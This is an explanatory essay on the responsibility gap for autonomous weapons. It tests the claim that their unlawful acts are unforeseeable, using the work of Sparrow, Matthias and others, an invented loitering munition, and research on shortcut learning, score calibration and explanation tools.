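# Are Autonomous Weapons Too Unpredictable for Anyone to Foresee Their Unlawful Acts?

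## The responsibility gap and the prediction claim behind it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For some twenty years, philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued over whether armies may use such weapons, and much of the argument has been about blame. If one of these weapons kills people whom the laws of war protect, somebody ought to answer for it. But if nobody could have known what the weapon would do, it seems unfair to blame the officer who activated it, and some critics conclude that there would be nobody left to blame. Their moral conclusion relies on the factual claim that nobody can predict what these weapons will do, which we can check against how engineers build and test them.

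The claim also bears on arms control. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it would be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. Such a rule requires a way to tell which weapons are unpredictable. It also assumes that some autonomous weapons are predictable enough to permit, which the blanket version of the prediction claim denies.

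### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Other definitions exist, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on any. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a current problem for the Pentagon too.

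Under the directive, a weapon's classification depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a class such as "tanks of this model" does not. So a missile that homes in on a column its operator has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank it can find is autonomous, even if the two have the same seeker and warhead. Such a weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can call off an attack; the directive's term for this kind is "operator-supervised".

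The definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not every autonomous weapon relies on it. The same article observes that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when, or where. That uncertainty follows from the definition, and the dispute is over how much else the operator may not know.

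Existing weapons vary in how much they do without human control. Ann-Katrien Oimann's *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), a survey of the philosophical debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), starts with defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets under human supervision. Israel's Harop searches an area for targets that meet set criteria and destroys the ones it finds. At the far end, Oimann places the Kargu-2, a drone that classifies objects by machine learning. A UN panel reported that one may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. If it did, that would be a rare case of a machine choosing human targets in a changing environment by itself. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but its revised targeting doctrine, described in NDTV's *Pentagon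 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, allows that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

### The surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the best-known statement of the worry about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine fully understood the situation and had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten other enemy soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine does it.

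Sparrow considers who could be held responsible, including the programmers. If they warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sent it into battle anyway. If the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

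The commanding officer is the next natural candidate for responsibility. Armies already hold an officer responsible when artillery shells land off target, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order to fire. Sparrow grants that this reasoning might work for a weapon that is merely unreliable. He denies that it works for one that really chooses its own targets, and his objection is as much about control as about prediction.

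The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that holding something responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires it to be able to suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong party. No existing or planned weapon comes close to having that capacity.

A responsibility gap arises when someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines in general create this gap, because their makers and operators cannot in principle predict what the machines will do and so cannot justly be blamed for it.

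Not every wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon would create a responsibility gap. In what Oimann calls easy cases, a software engineer programs the weapon to target civilians or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack, so the weapon is a tool and the culprit is obvious. A gap can arise only in hard cases, like the one Sparrow constructs in his story, where the weapon does harm though no human acted intentionally or carelessly.

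Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for one. He objects to a weapon whose nature makes this the typical result. A responsibility gap in one of a great many attacks would therefore be regrettable, but it would not by itself make the weapon unethical to use. He argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths one causes. Dropping this requirement, in his view, treats the enemy like vermin and denies the relatives of the dead an answer about who killed them and why. He also says that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go awry. The aircraft in the story is a machine of the future.

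### The argument in four steps

Take the deployer to be the commander or operator who decides to use the weapon in a given place and time. The argument from prediction then goes:

1. Nobody can predict how an autonomous weapon will behave.
2. So no deployer can foresee its unlawful acts.
3. So nobody can fairly blame the deployer for those acts.
4. Nor can anyone fairly blame the programmer, the manufacturer or the machine.

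If all four steps hold, there is a responsibility gap. Steps 1 and 2 together form the unpredictability premise, the claim that autonomous weapons are so unpredictable that no deployer can foresee their unlawful acts.

Besides the premise, step 3 needs a moral principle. Matthias's is that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among alternatives in light of them. Step 4 rules out the candidates for responsibility one by one, much as Sparrow does. Both steps have large literatures, on negligence, command responsibility and the purpose of punishment. The discussion below tests steps 1 and 2.

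Even if those two claims fail, another argument for a responsibility gap could still succeed, for instance that the deployer lacks control over the weapon even where she can predict it quite well. But the case for the gap would then rest on control, and evidence about how unpredictable these machines are would no longer settle much.

The premise also covers all autonomous weapons, so a single one whose unlawful acts a competent officer could foresee would refute it. A ship's gun that fires automatically at anything approaching above a certain speed looks like a plausible counterexample. A defender of the premise would probably narrow it to weapons that use machine learning, or to those that keep learning after an army has started using them. Whether these narrower versions are any better depends on how the weapon works internally.

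### Rules, frozen models and models that keep learning

The oldest way to make a machine pick targets is to write the rules by hand. An engineer might specify that the weapon attacks any object that is hotter than its surroundings by a certain amount, between six and ten metres long, and moving on the ground. Anyone who can read the code can see what it does with an object of a given heat and length. Matthias says that the programmer controls the behaviour of such a machine "in every single detail", and that errors are always the programmer's. This is slightly too optimistic, because long programs contain many bugs that their programmers never anticipated, but someone can still read the rules to find and correct one that is wrong.

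A learned model is software whose behaviour engineers have fitted to example data, or to trial and error, instead of writing it as rules. The usual kind today is a neural network. Take one whose job is to recognise armoured vehicles in pictures. A picture reaches it as a long list of numbers, one or more for the brightness of each dot. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies every one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With three inputs that comes to

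output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃),

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and at the end there is a score: 0.94 for "armoured vehicle", say. Everything the network has "learned" is in the weights, and a large network has millions of them or more.

Training sets the weights. Engineers collect many pictures that people have already labelled, feed one in, and compare the score with the label. An automatic procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller. They repeat this until the network makes few mistakes. No one ever writes down what a tank looks like. Matthias notes that a network can in this way learn distinctions for which its own trainer could not have written a procedure, which is a large part of why people want such networks.

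The engineers then test the network on pictures they kept out of the training set, counting its errors without changing its weights. If it gets 30 out of 1,000 wrong, its failure rate is 3 per cent on pictures of that sort. In use, the network does the same calculations, but the pictures come from a camera over a battlefield and nobody is there to supply the right answers.

If engineers fix a learned model's weights (its internal values) before the weapon goes into service, so that they no longer change in use, the model is called frozen. Nobody can read a list of rules off a frozen model, but it will give the same picture the same score every time unless someone has built in randomness. The model in the field is also the same one the testers examined.

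The remaining design has no such fixed point, because the model keeps learning in use. Matthias gives the example of lift software that continually adjusts to the traffic in an office tower. When a week-long conference draws crowds to one floor, the software starts leaving idle lifts there, and it has to unlearn this when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable in normal operation. A month after installation, its weights are no longer the ones anybody tested. The 2023 US directive would require a weapon that changed in this way to be tested again.

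The literature sometimes conflates the last two designs. Matthias presents trial-and-error learning as something a machine does on the job. It can be, but engineers can also let a model make its errors in a simulator and freeze the result before anyone fields it. Oimann's phrase "black-box systems with self-learning capacity" describes models that people cannot read and that are still changing, which are separate properties. A frozen model has only the first, so someone who says that a weapon "learns" may mean either that it learned before it was fielded or that it will keep changing in use.

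### An invented munition

It will help to have one weapon to keep coming back to. The following one is invented, though not by much.

The weapon is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The deployer marks out a square nine kilometres on a side and sets a time limit of one hour. The munition searches the square with a camera, and a frozen model scores the images. If anything scores above 0.9 for "armoured vehicle", the munition attacks it without first requesting approval. If the hour runs out, it disarms itself and comes down at a set point. Its makers tested it over open farmland, in daylight and dry weather, and the army approved it for those conditions. A weapon's operating envelope is the set of places, times, targets and conditions that its testing and approval cover.

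The Harop works in a broadly similar way, as did the design for LOCAAS, a US Air Force project that Sparrow describes. LOCAAS was to search an area of 33 square miles (about the size of the square above) with a laser radar for missile launchers and armour. The invented munition counts as autonomous under the directive because "armoured vehicles" is a class of target, and nobody has selected a particular vehicle. Its deployer knows the area, the hour, the kind of target and, if she has read them, the test results, but she does not know which vehicle it will hit or whether there is one there.

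The munition is much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft and has no motives or views about prisoners, but it could still kill soldiers who are surrendering. Suppose a tank crew stops in a field, climbs onto the hull and raises a white flag. The munition scores the tank at 0.97 and dives. Anyone who had read the specification could have predicted this dreadful outcome, because the munition isn't designed to detect white flags. Now suppose it passes over a farmer on a tractor with a long boom, and the model gives the tractor 0.93 for reasons nobody can find in its weights. The deployer may have known from the tests that roughly this kind of mistake happens, but she could hardly have known that the model would misidentify this particular tractor.

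## What kind of unpredictability the argument needs

Whether the deployer in that example could have foreseen the attack on the tractor depends on how much detail foresight requires. People who call autonomous weapons unpredictable may mean only that nobody knows which attack will go wrong, or that nobody has any idea what the machines will do. Only some meanings would excuse her. Sparrow's article is the place to start because many later writers take their argument from it and because it relies on prediction less than some of them suggest.

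### Sparrow on prediction and autonomy

Two passages in the article do sound like the argument from prediction. Sparrow expects machines that learn from experience to become "somewhat unpredictable" quite quickly, and he thinks this is enough to raise difficult ethical questions. He also says that at some point we can no longer hold programmers responsible for outcomes they could "neither control nor predict".

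His discussion of the commanding officer suggests the opposite. He compares these weapons to artillery shells that go astray, and on that comparison the officer may be responsible for a weapon that is merely hard to predict. He finds this an odd way to think about "smart" weapons, though. If autonomy were just a limit on prediction, we could be less confident that a more autonomous weapon would attack the targets we intended, but people normally think of smart bombs as more reliable than ordinary ones. He concludes that the autonomy of these machines must involve more than unpredictability.

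For Sparrow, the machine must also choose what it does. Its orders influence its actions without determining them, and it acts for reasons that depend on its own internal states. Randomness does not count as choice, so a weapon that flipped a coin before firing would be hard to predict but no more autonomous than a rifle. His argument rests on the general principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack a different target is somewhat mysterious, and he leaves the problem of free will to others.

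Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers shows that his argument doesn't depend on unpredictability. He says that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. The adults who send the child still do not control the child, and Sparrow thinks this makes it doubtful that we can hold them responsible for what the child does. Since he also holds the officer responsible for artillery fire whose results are hard to predict, unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for the responsibility gap he has in mind. It is more a result of autonomy, since a machine that makes its own choices will often surprise people. His remark about programmers is harder to fit into this reading, because it mentions prediction alongside control, but he goes on to say that it is the machine's autonomy that breaks the connection between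 the programmers and the results.

Critics often give prediction a larger role. Swoboda (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reads Sparrow's general idea as being that nobody can be responsible because nobody can predict or control the weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* relies entirely on prediction, arguing that if commanders cannot reliably foresee how a weapon will operate, it is difficult to hold them responsible when it violates the law of armed conflict. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, are more careful. They also describe the designer's excuse in terms of control and prediction, but they distinguish Matthias's responsibility gap from Sparrow's. Matthias's arises when a machine adapts to its surroundings and so is no longer fully predictable, while Sparrow's arises when a machine has some of the autonomy of a responsible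 person but not enough to be responsible itself.

The four-step argument is therefore closer to Matthias's than to Sparrow's, and refuting it would not refute Sparrow's. It has one advantage over Sparrow's in that it could apply to weapons that exist. The invented munition has no ends of its own and doesn't choose anything in Sparrow's sense, so if its use creates a responsibility gap, the reason must be something like unpredictability.

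Foresight also matters to the best-known reply to Sparrow's comparison, in which Simpson and Müller discuss two cases of children who killed. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody was fully responsible, assuming the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder. The second case is the Lord's Resistance Army, a militia that abducted and armed children in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller hold its leaders responsible for the killings those children carried out, because people who arm children and lead them into battle know very well what is likely to follow. The children in the two cases may have been about equally autonomous, but the adults differed in what they did and in what they could foresee. Simpson and Müller want to treat those who deploy autonomous weapons like the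 militia's leaders, and they could hardly do so if the unpredictability premise were true.

### Which attack, how often, and in what way

A deployer might not know which attack will go wrong, how often attacks go wrong (the failure rate), or in what ways they go wrong (the failure modes, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank). She can know the rate without the modes, for instance if testers counted errors but never sorted them by type. She can also know that a munition mistakes tractors for tanks without knowing how often.

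Suppose that in tests 2 per cent of the munition's attacks hit the wrong object, and that an army then launches 50 attacks in the same conditions. Each attack has a 0.98 chance of hitting the right kind of object. If the attacks are independent of one another, the chance that all 50 do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

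If each attack has a 2 per cent chance of error, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one error in 50 attacks, and on average there will be one (50 × 0.02). Over 200 attacks, the chance of at least one error rises to about 98 per cent. The army can therefore foresee that an error is likely, even though nobody can say in advance which attack will go wrong.

The errors may not be independent, as this calculation assumes. If most of them happen in one valley where the farmers own an unusual tractor, they will cluster, and a run of 50 attacks with no error becomes more likely even though the average stays the same. The risk also depends on how many attacks a person is responsible for. A lieutenant who orders one attack faces a 2 per cent risk of hitting a wrong target, while the general who approves the whole campaign should expect a wrong target somewhere in it. We therefore have to say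 which of them we mean when we ask whether "the deployer" could foresee the error.

Not knowing which attack will go wrong cannot support the premise. A gunner doesn't know which shell will stray either. If that ruled out foresight, nobody could foresee the harm done by artillery, and Sparrow's officer would have an excuse that Sparrow refuses her. The same is true in medicine. Simpson and Müller suppose that the malaria drug Mefloquine should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is within that limit, but a regulator can find out by counting cases across many patients. Likewise, one burning tractor is poor evidence about whether the munition is worse than its makers claimed.

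Not knowing the failure rate is more serious. A deployer might know only that somewhere between one attack in a thousand and one in five will hit the wrong object. Over 50 attacks, the chance of at least one error then ranges from about 5 per cent to near certainty. She cannot tell whether she is taking a remote risk or ordering an operation that will almost surely kill the wrong people. If every deployer of every autonomous weapon were in her position, the premise would be quite plausible.

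But a failure rate holds for a particular machine in particular conditions, and an army may know it for one use and not for another. Simpson and Müller describe how bridge engineers deal with this by specifying the temperatures a bridge must withstand, the number of years it must last, and the strongest earthquake and heaviest vehicle it must bear. The engineers are responsible for what happens within those limits. A flood expected only once in 300 years may destroy the bridge without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller accept that engineered systems can in this way cause deaths for which no one is responsible, but nobody concludes from this that the behaviour of bridges is unforeseeable. The corresponding limits for a weapon are called its operating envelope.

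A failure rate also covers only what the testers counted as a failure. The 2 per cent in the example is the rate at which the munition hits the wrong object. Some of those objects will be rocks or burnt-out wrecks, which are not unlawful to hit. An attack on a tank whose crew is waving a white flag would be unlawful, but it would be recorded as a success because the munition hit a tank. To foresee unlawful acts, a deployer has to know something about the failure modes as well as the failure rate.

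The premise looks strongest here. A deployer who has heard about tractors with long booms can choose a square without farms or wait until the harvest is in, but one who has only the 2 per cent figure can do neither. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research published a study of how bad or mismatched data cause military autonomous systems to fail (UNIDIR, 2021). Its author, Arthur Holland Michel, said of such systems that "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If he is right, a deployer can be sure that something will eventually go wrong and still be unable to say what.

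Taken literally, the statement is too strong. Anyone could work out from the munition's specification that it might attack the surrendering crew. There is also some evidence that complex autonomous machines fail in a manageable number of ways. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws on an analysis of crashes that companies reported to the US road safety regulator. The failures of self-driving cars in San Francisco fell into four general modes, including missed detections, which is a small number for machines driving around a busy city. But the analysis came after the crashes, and no enemy was looking for new ways to make the cars fail. It is therefore better evidence that people can eventually list failure modes than that they can list them before anyone is killed.

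How foreseeable a failure mode is also depends on how specifically we describe it. Everyone can foresee that the munition will some day hit a civilian vehicle, but perhaps no one could foresee that it would hit a tractor with its boom half raised and the sun behind it. The law has not settled how specific the description should be. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether a reckless person must have recognised the specific type of harm that occurred, or only a general category that includes it. A defender of the premise can't rely on ever more specific descriptions, because any accident, including one with artillery, is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. She has to point to unlawful acts of a kind that a competent officer would not have had in mind under any reasonable description, or acts of a familiar kind at a rate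 the officer could not have estimated.

### Single acts and overall behaviour

In his reply to Sparrow, Swoboda argues that a programmer can predict an autonomous weapon's "non-local" behaviour, which is roughly how it behaves overall rather than at one moment. Chess programs are the usual example. Their builders often can't predict the next move, since they would then play as well as the program, but they can predict that its moves will tend towards winning. Swoboda holds that this kind of prediction, together with control over when and how the weapon learns, is enough to make the programmer responsible.

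This answer to the premise is incomplete. The builders of a chess program know its goal, and the designer of the munition knows that it will mostly go for armoured vehicles. But unlawful acts are usually exceptions to that tendency, and someone can predict the tendency very well without knowing anything about the exceptions. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* says that individual drones in a swarm may act unpredictably, and that this may make the swarm more reliable at achieving its overall objective. But someone who can predict that a swarm will destroy an air-defence site may still be unable to predict whether it will also hit the clinic next door.

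Swoboda's distinction works better if "overall behaviour" includes how often the weapon goes wrong and in what ways. The 2 per cent figure is then a useful non-local prediction. His argument is about what the programmer can predict, whereas the premise is about the deployer. This difference matters, but it need not be a large obstacle, because the programmer can write down a prediction about overall behaviour and give it to the deployer. An error table sorted by type of vehicle is still informative outside the laboratory. If the programmer doesn't share it, the deployer is ignorant because it was withheld, not because the weapon is unpredictable.

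### Strong and emergent autonomy

The legal scholar Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, holds that autonomous weapons will behave in ways that are "inherently unpredictable and dangerous". She still thinks people can be responsible, because several people contribute to what such a weapon does and their contributions can create overlapping chains of criminal and civil responsibility.

As Danaher explains, she also distinguishes two senses in which people call a robot autonomous. A robot has strong autonomy if it can act on internal reasons and in light of its own experience. It has emergent autonomy if its behaviour depends on sensor data, which may be unpredictable, and on probabilistic reasoning that it uses to learn and correct errors. Sparrow's aircraft is strongly autonomous. The weapons that armies build today are at most emergently autonomous, and it is emergent autonomy that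 makes the gap depend on what people can foresee.

Danaher's discussion suggests that a more intelligent machine could be easier to predict than a less intelligent one. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior answers for the crimes of subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This assumes that subordinates behave rationally and predictably enough for her to know. Danaher thinks that a strongly autonomous robot might do so and that an emergently autonomous one might not. Sparrow's own story supports this. The aircraft may have bombed the column because guarding prisoners was too much trouble, and an experienced officer would recognise that motive at once, since human soldiers have killed prisoners for the same reason. Understanding human motives would not help the officer predict the behaviour of a network that scores a tractor at 0.93.

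The definition of emergent autonomy combines two sources of unpredictability, learning in the field and sensor data. The munition has only the second, because its model is frozen. The sensor data are hardest to predict for the designer, who may not know which country the army will fight in. The commander can predict them much better, because she has maps, reconnaissance and perhaps a patrol that drove through the square last week. If the model did involve some randomness, a tester could show it the same scene a thousand times and count the different outcomes, which neither the designer nor the commander could work out by reasoning alone.

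### Predictable to the tester, unpredictable to the commander

UNIDIR distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A weapon is technically predictable to the extent that it performs in use as it did in tests, and operationally predictable to the extent that the people deploying it can anticipate what it will do at a particular time and place.

A munition that never made a mistake would still be hard to predict operationally. It would hit only enemy armour, but its deployer would not know which tank it would hit, at what minute, or on which side of the river. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree, because their environment triggers them. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that mobile weapons make it harder for an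 operator to predict where and when an attack will take place. Both organisations recommend limits on area and time as a remedy, such as the munition's square and one-hour limit.

Operational unpredictability supports the premise only when the weapon might hit unlawful targets and the deployer can't rule them out. Miller (2025), a philosopher who treats the loss of predictability as a matter of degree, says that whether it is acceptable depends on circumstances such as the size of the warhead, the range of the weapon and how near civilians are. One of his examples is trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago. A deployer there may be unable to say which vehicle the munition will strike but still have good grounds for thinking that it won't be a farmer's. The munition would be just as prone to mistaking tractors for targets, so it would be no more predictable in the technical sense,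 but it would have little chance to kill a farmer.

This dependence on the user and the place explains some statements that otherwise sound contradictory. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, refer to the "inherently unpredictable" character of autonomous weapons. They also say that predictability is not fixed or universally measurable, because it varies with the environment and with how well the people involved can understand the system. They find that weapons with limited autonomy in specific tasks, under specific conditions, could comply with the law, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no deployer can ever foresee an unlawful act.

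Knowledge about one weapon is usually spread over several people. In the case of the tractor, the designer might know that the training pictures contained hardly any farm machinery, the tester that a third of the munition's errors involved vehicles with long booms, and the commander that the harvest began yesterday. None of them alone would expect the munition to attack a farmer, but they probably would if they shared what they knew. The campaign group Article 36 argues that human users are responsible for using a weapon appropriately, and that without a sufficient understanding of the system they lose the ability to predict what it will do.

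One could object that this asks too much of a young officer under fire, who will not read a test report. Spazian and colleagues make a related point, that a duty to understand and anticipate these systems may burden people more heavily than conventional weapons do. The objection might well excuse the officer, and it might also lead us to blame whoever sent her out with a weapon that nobody had explained to her. But the premise is that no deployer can foresee the weapon's unlawful acts, and a deployer who was never told about the tractors is not evidence for that. To support the premise, we would need unlawful acts that a deployer could not have anticipated, in kind or in frequency, even after the designers and testers had told her everything they could find out.

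## Learned models that cannot be read and may keep changing

Designers and testers can tell a deployer only what they find out about a weapon, and neural networks make finding out harder in two ways. First, nobody can read from the weights why the munition gave the tractor 0.93. Second, if a weapon's weights keep changing after the army has fielded it, what the testers found may no longer be true. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) combines these problems, much as Oimann's phrase about black boxes did, when it describes autonomous weapons as opaque systems whose algorithms evolve through machine learning. The munition has only the first problem, so it shows how much unreadable weights alone support the premise.

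### From a picture to a score

Suppose the munition's software cuts an object out of the camera image as a square of 100 by 100 dots. Each dot has a brightness for red, green and blue, so the network receives 30,000 numbers. A unit in the first layer takes in only a small patch, say three dots by three. Leave colour aside, and let the unit's weights be −1 for the three dots on the left, 0 for those in the middle and +1 for those on the right. A patch that is dark on the left (10) and bright on the right (90) then gives

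3 × 90 − 3 × 10 = 240,

while an evenly lit patch gives 0. The unit responds to one kind of vertical edge. The network applies the same nine weights to every patch, which produces a map of where such edges are, and other units produce maps of other patterns.

Later layers combine these maps, then combine the combinations, and after a few layers it becomes hard to put a name to what a unit responds to. One unit may give a high output for turrets and also for cement mixers and round hay bales. Two hundred others may each carry a little information about turrets without responding to turrets in particular. The last layer multiplies several hundred such outputs by weights and adds up the results. If the total is 2.6, a standard formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

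1 / (1 + e^(−2.6)) ≈ 0.93.

This is the tractor's score, and it is above the munition's threshold of 0.9.

An engineer can inspect every number in this calculation, but she won't find a line such as "attack if it has a turret". Training didn't have to produce one, because anything in the pictures that correlated with the label could help reduce the errors. The rule is fully stated only in the calculation's millions of multiplications, and she can learn no more about the next tractor by reading them than by running them. Opacity means that people cannot read from a model why it gave a particular output.

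Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two degrees of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but there is too much of it to follow, and opaque in principle if no human could understand it. They think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. They also consider a system opaque in principle if it can rewrite its own program during operation, because nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running, though this reason doesn't apply to a frozen model.

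### Shortcuts and overconfident scores

A model can learn to rely on a background cue that happened to go with the target in its training pictures, a problem engineers call shortcut learning. People who teach machine learning often illustrate it with a story about a network that the US Army trained to find tanks, though nobody has traced the experiment and the story is probably a legend. In the story, the network did well until somebody noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny ones, so it had only learned to recognise the weather.

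In 2018 John Zech and colleagues measured the effect in networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about one in a hundred from the other, so an X-ray's source was a good clue to the diagnosis. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so a pneumonia network could have used that clue. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia network rated the patient with pneumonia as more likely to have it about 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, and about 82 per cent of the time on X-rays from a third.

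Something similar could explain the tractor. Suppose most of the munition's training pictures of tanks also showed fresh track marks in mud. A farmer's ruts might then raise the model's score for anything at the end of them. The held-out test pictures usually come from the same collection, so track marks would appear with tanks there too, and the model would pass. Testers could catch the error with pictures of ruts and no tanks, but only if one of them thought to try it. If the model contained a readable rule such as "attack if there are track marks", reviewers could find the error by reading the rule, without having to suspect it first.

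The score can also mislead. A score of 0.93 means a 93 per cent chance that the object is an armoured vehicle only if about 93 per cent of objects with scores near that are armoured vehicles, and nothing in the calculation guarantees this. Chuan Guo and colleagues tested several networks for this in 2017. For one with 110 layers, which sorted small pictures into a hundred classes, scores and accuracy differed by about 16 percentage points on average, mostly because the scores were too high.

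They also found a simple remedy. Dividing the totals in the last layer by a fixed number before turning them into scores reduced the average gap to about one point. If the right number for the munition were 2, the tractor's total would fall from 2.6 to 1.3 and its score to 0.79, below the threshold. But the score of the surrendering crew's tank would also fall below the threshold, from 0.97 to 0.85, so the munition would attack neither. The correction brings the scores closer to the model's actual accuracy without making it any better at telling tractors from tanks. It works even if nobody understands the network, at least on pictures like those the engineers used to choose the number.

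### What opacity takes away

Opacity does not by itself make a system unpredictable, though many statements of the premise infer one from the other. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reject the assumption that testing ensures predictability, arguing that we neither understand nor control the inner workings of these systems. But a tester can count how often a munition hits the wrong object without knowing why any of the errors happened. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out how it relieves pain, and by then they knew a good deal about its effects on patients. Conversely, a program that anyone can read may still behave in ways its programmers didn't expect, as bugs in older software regularly show.

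Suppose that in tests over the same farmland, the handwritten rule described earlier, which goes by heat, length and movement, picks the wrong object in 30 per cent of attacks and the munition's learned model in 2 per cent. The learned model is far safer, and its failure rate is just as well known. But someone who reads the rule can list what it will wrongly attack before the first test: lorries, ambulances and tractors pulling trailers, because all of them are warm, moving and the right length. The testers of the learned model will discover that it makes mistakes about tractors with booms only if one turns up.

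So opacity removes some, but not all, advance warning of failure modes. The designers know which objects look roughly like tanks, that networks of this type take shortcuts, and, if they check, how few farm machines were in the training pictures. From this they could predict that the munition will sometimes mistake large civilian vehicles for armour, though perhaps not that booms would be the reason. Opacity mainly hides errors involving objects that would not make a person think of a tank, such as a bus shelter with an unlucky shadow. How common those errors are depends on the particular model, and Colijn and Podar address the question only with invented scenarios.

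### What explanation tools can show

Engineers can recover part of the missing warning with tools that show which parts of a picture affected the model's score. The simplest covers one part of the picture with a grey patch and runs the model again. If covering the boom lowers the tractor's score from 0.93 to 0.40 and covering the wheels hardly changes it, the boom mattered. Repeating this across the whole picture gives a heat map of the parts that raised the score. Other tools calculate such maps from the network's weights, or fit a simple formula that approximates the model's output for pictures very similar to the original.

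In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether this kind of help exposes a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed some of its results to 27 graduate students. Twelve of them suspected the snow, and 25 did after also seeing which parts of the pictures the classifier relied on. With a heat map, someone testing the munition could likewise learn from a single unexplained attack that booms may be a problem.

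But a heat map can look convincing and be wrong. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of networks with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, apparently because they mostly trace the edges in the picture. More recent tools are designed to follow the intermediate steps inside a network. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied their own tools to one of the company's language models and reported a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

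Even a perfect heat map would explain the model's output only for a picture that somebody already has. A tester can use heat maps to sort the errors she has collected into kinds and to look for correct answers that the model gave for bad reasons, but she can't use them to show that her list of failure modes is complete.

Wood and Rebera accept that such tools help a commander set limits on a weapon, but don't think they are enough. They imagine security services that use an opaque model to flag threats. The model flags an unarmed person, an officer looks at the footage, and nothing further happens. In an autonomous weapon, the same error leads to an attack. Wood and Rebera argue that the users of such a weapon may not know what mistakes it can make, and so may be unable to choose restrictions that would prevent them. They would therefore, by default, not deploy an opaque system if a human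 or a "deterministic" system could do the job. They seem to want a system that people can understand, but "deterministic" is a misleading word for that, since a frozen network without built-in randomness is deterministic too.

Wood and Rebera allow an exception when a commander has more decisions to make than she can make well. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. An officer who faces attacks on several fronts might let a system intercept incoming missiles so that she has enough judgement left for everything else. She still needs a rough idea of what mistakes the system makes and how serious they are, and she should not deploy it without one. They think officers can acquire this idea partly by working with a system, as a skilled handler comes to know an animal.

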